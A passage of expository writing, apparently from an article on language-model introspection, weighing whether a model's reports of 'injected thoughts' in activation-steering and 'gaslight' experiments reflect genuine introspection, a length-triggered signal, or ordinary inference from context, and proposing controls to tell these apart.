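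However, an internal signal might simply trigger the words "injected thought", like the program that reports an alteration whenever a vector is long enough. Singh and colleagues would find the model's report more convincing if the model also used the signal for something else, such as hedging its answers when its processing was disturbed. Researchers could also try to separate the signal from whatever triggers it. For example, if the signal seems to depend on unusually long activation vectors, they could test the model on long vectors that occur without an injection and on injections that leave the length unchanged.

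Working out the cause may also require ordinary reasoning. *Introspection or entropy?* credits Mahowald with the example of a model that is thinking about trees, finds no mention of them in the conversation, and has learned that language models do not usually bring them up for no reason. The model infers that someone injected the thought. The first step depends on the model's internal state, but the others use the conversation and general knowledge. On a gaslight trial, the same reasoning would give the right answer, because the prompt is full of trees.

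The models in the gaslight experiment had little opportunity to reason like this because they had to answer before writing anything else. If researchers let them think in writing first, they might distinguish the two causes better. But the injection could then affect what they wrote, and they could find clues to it in their own text.
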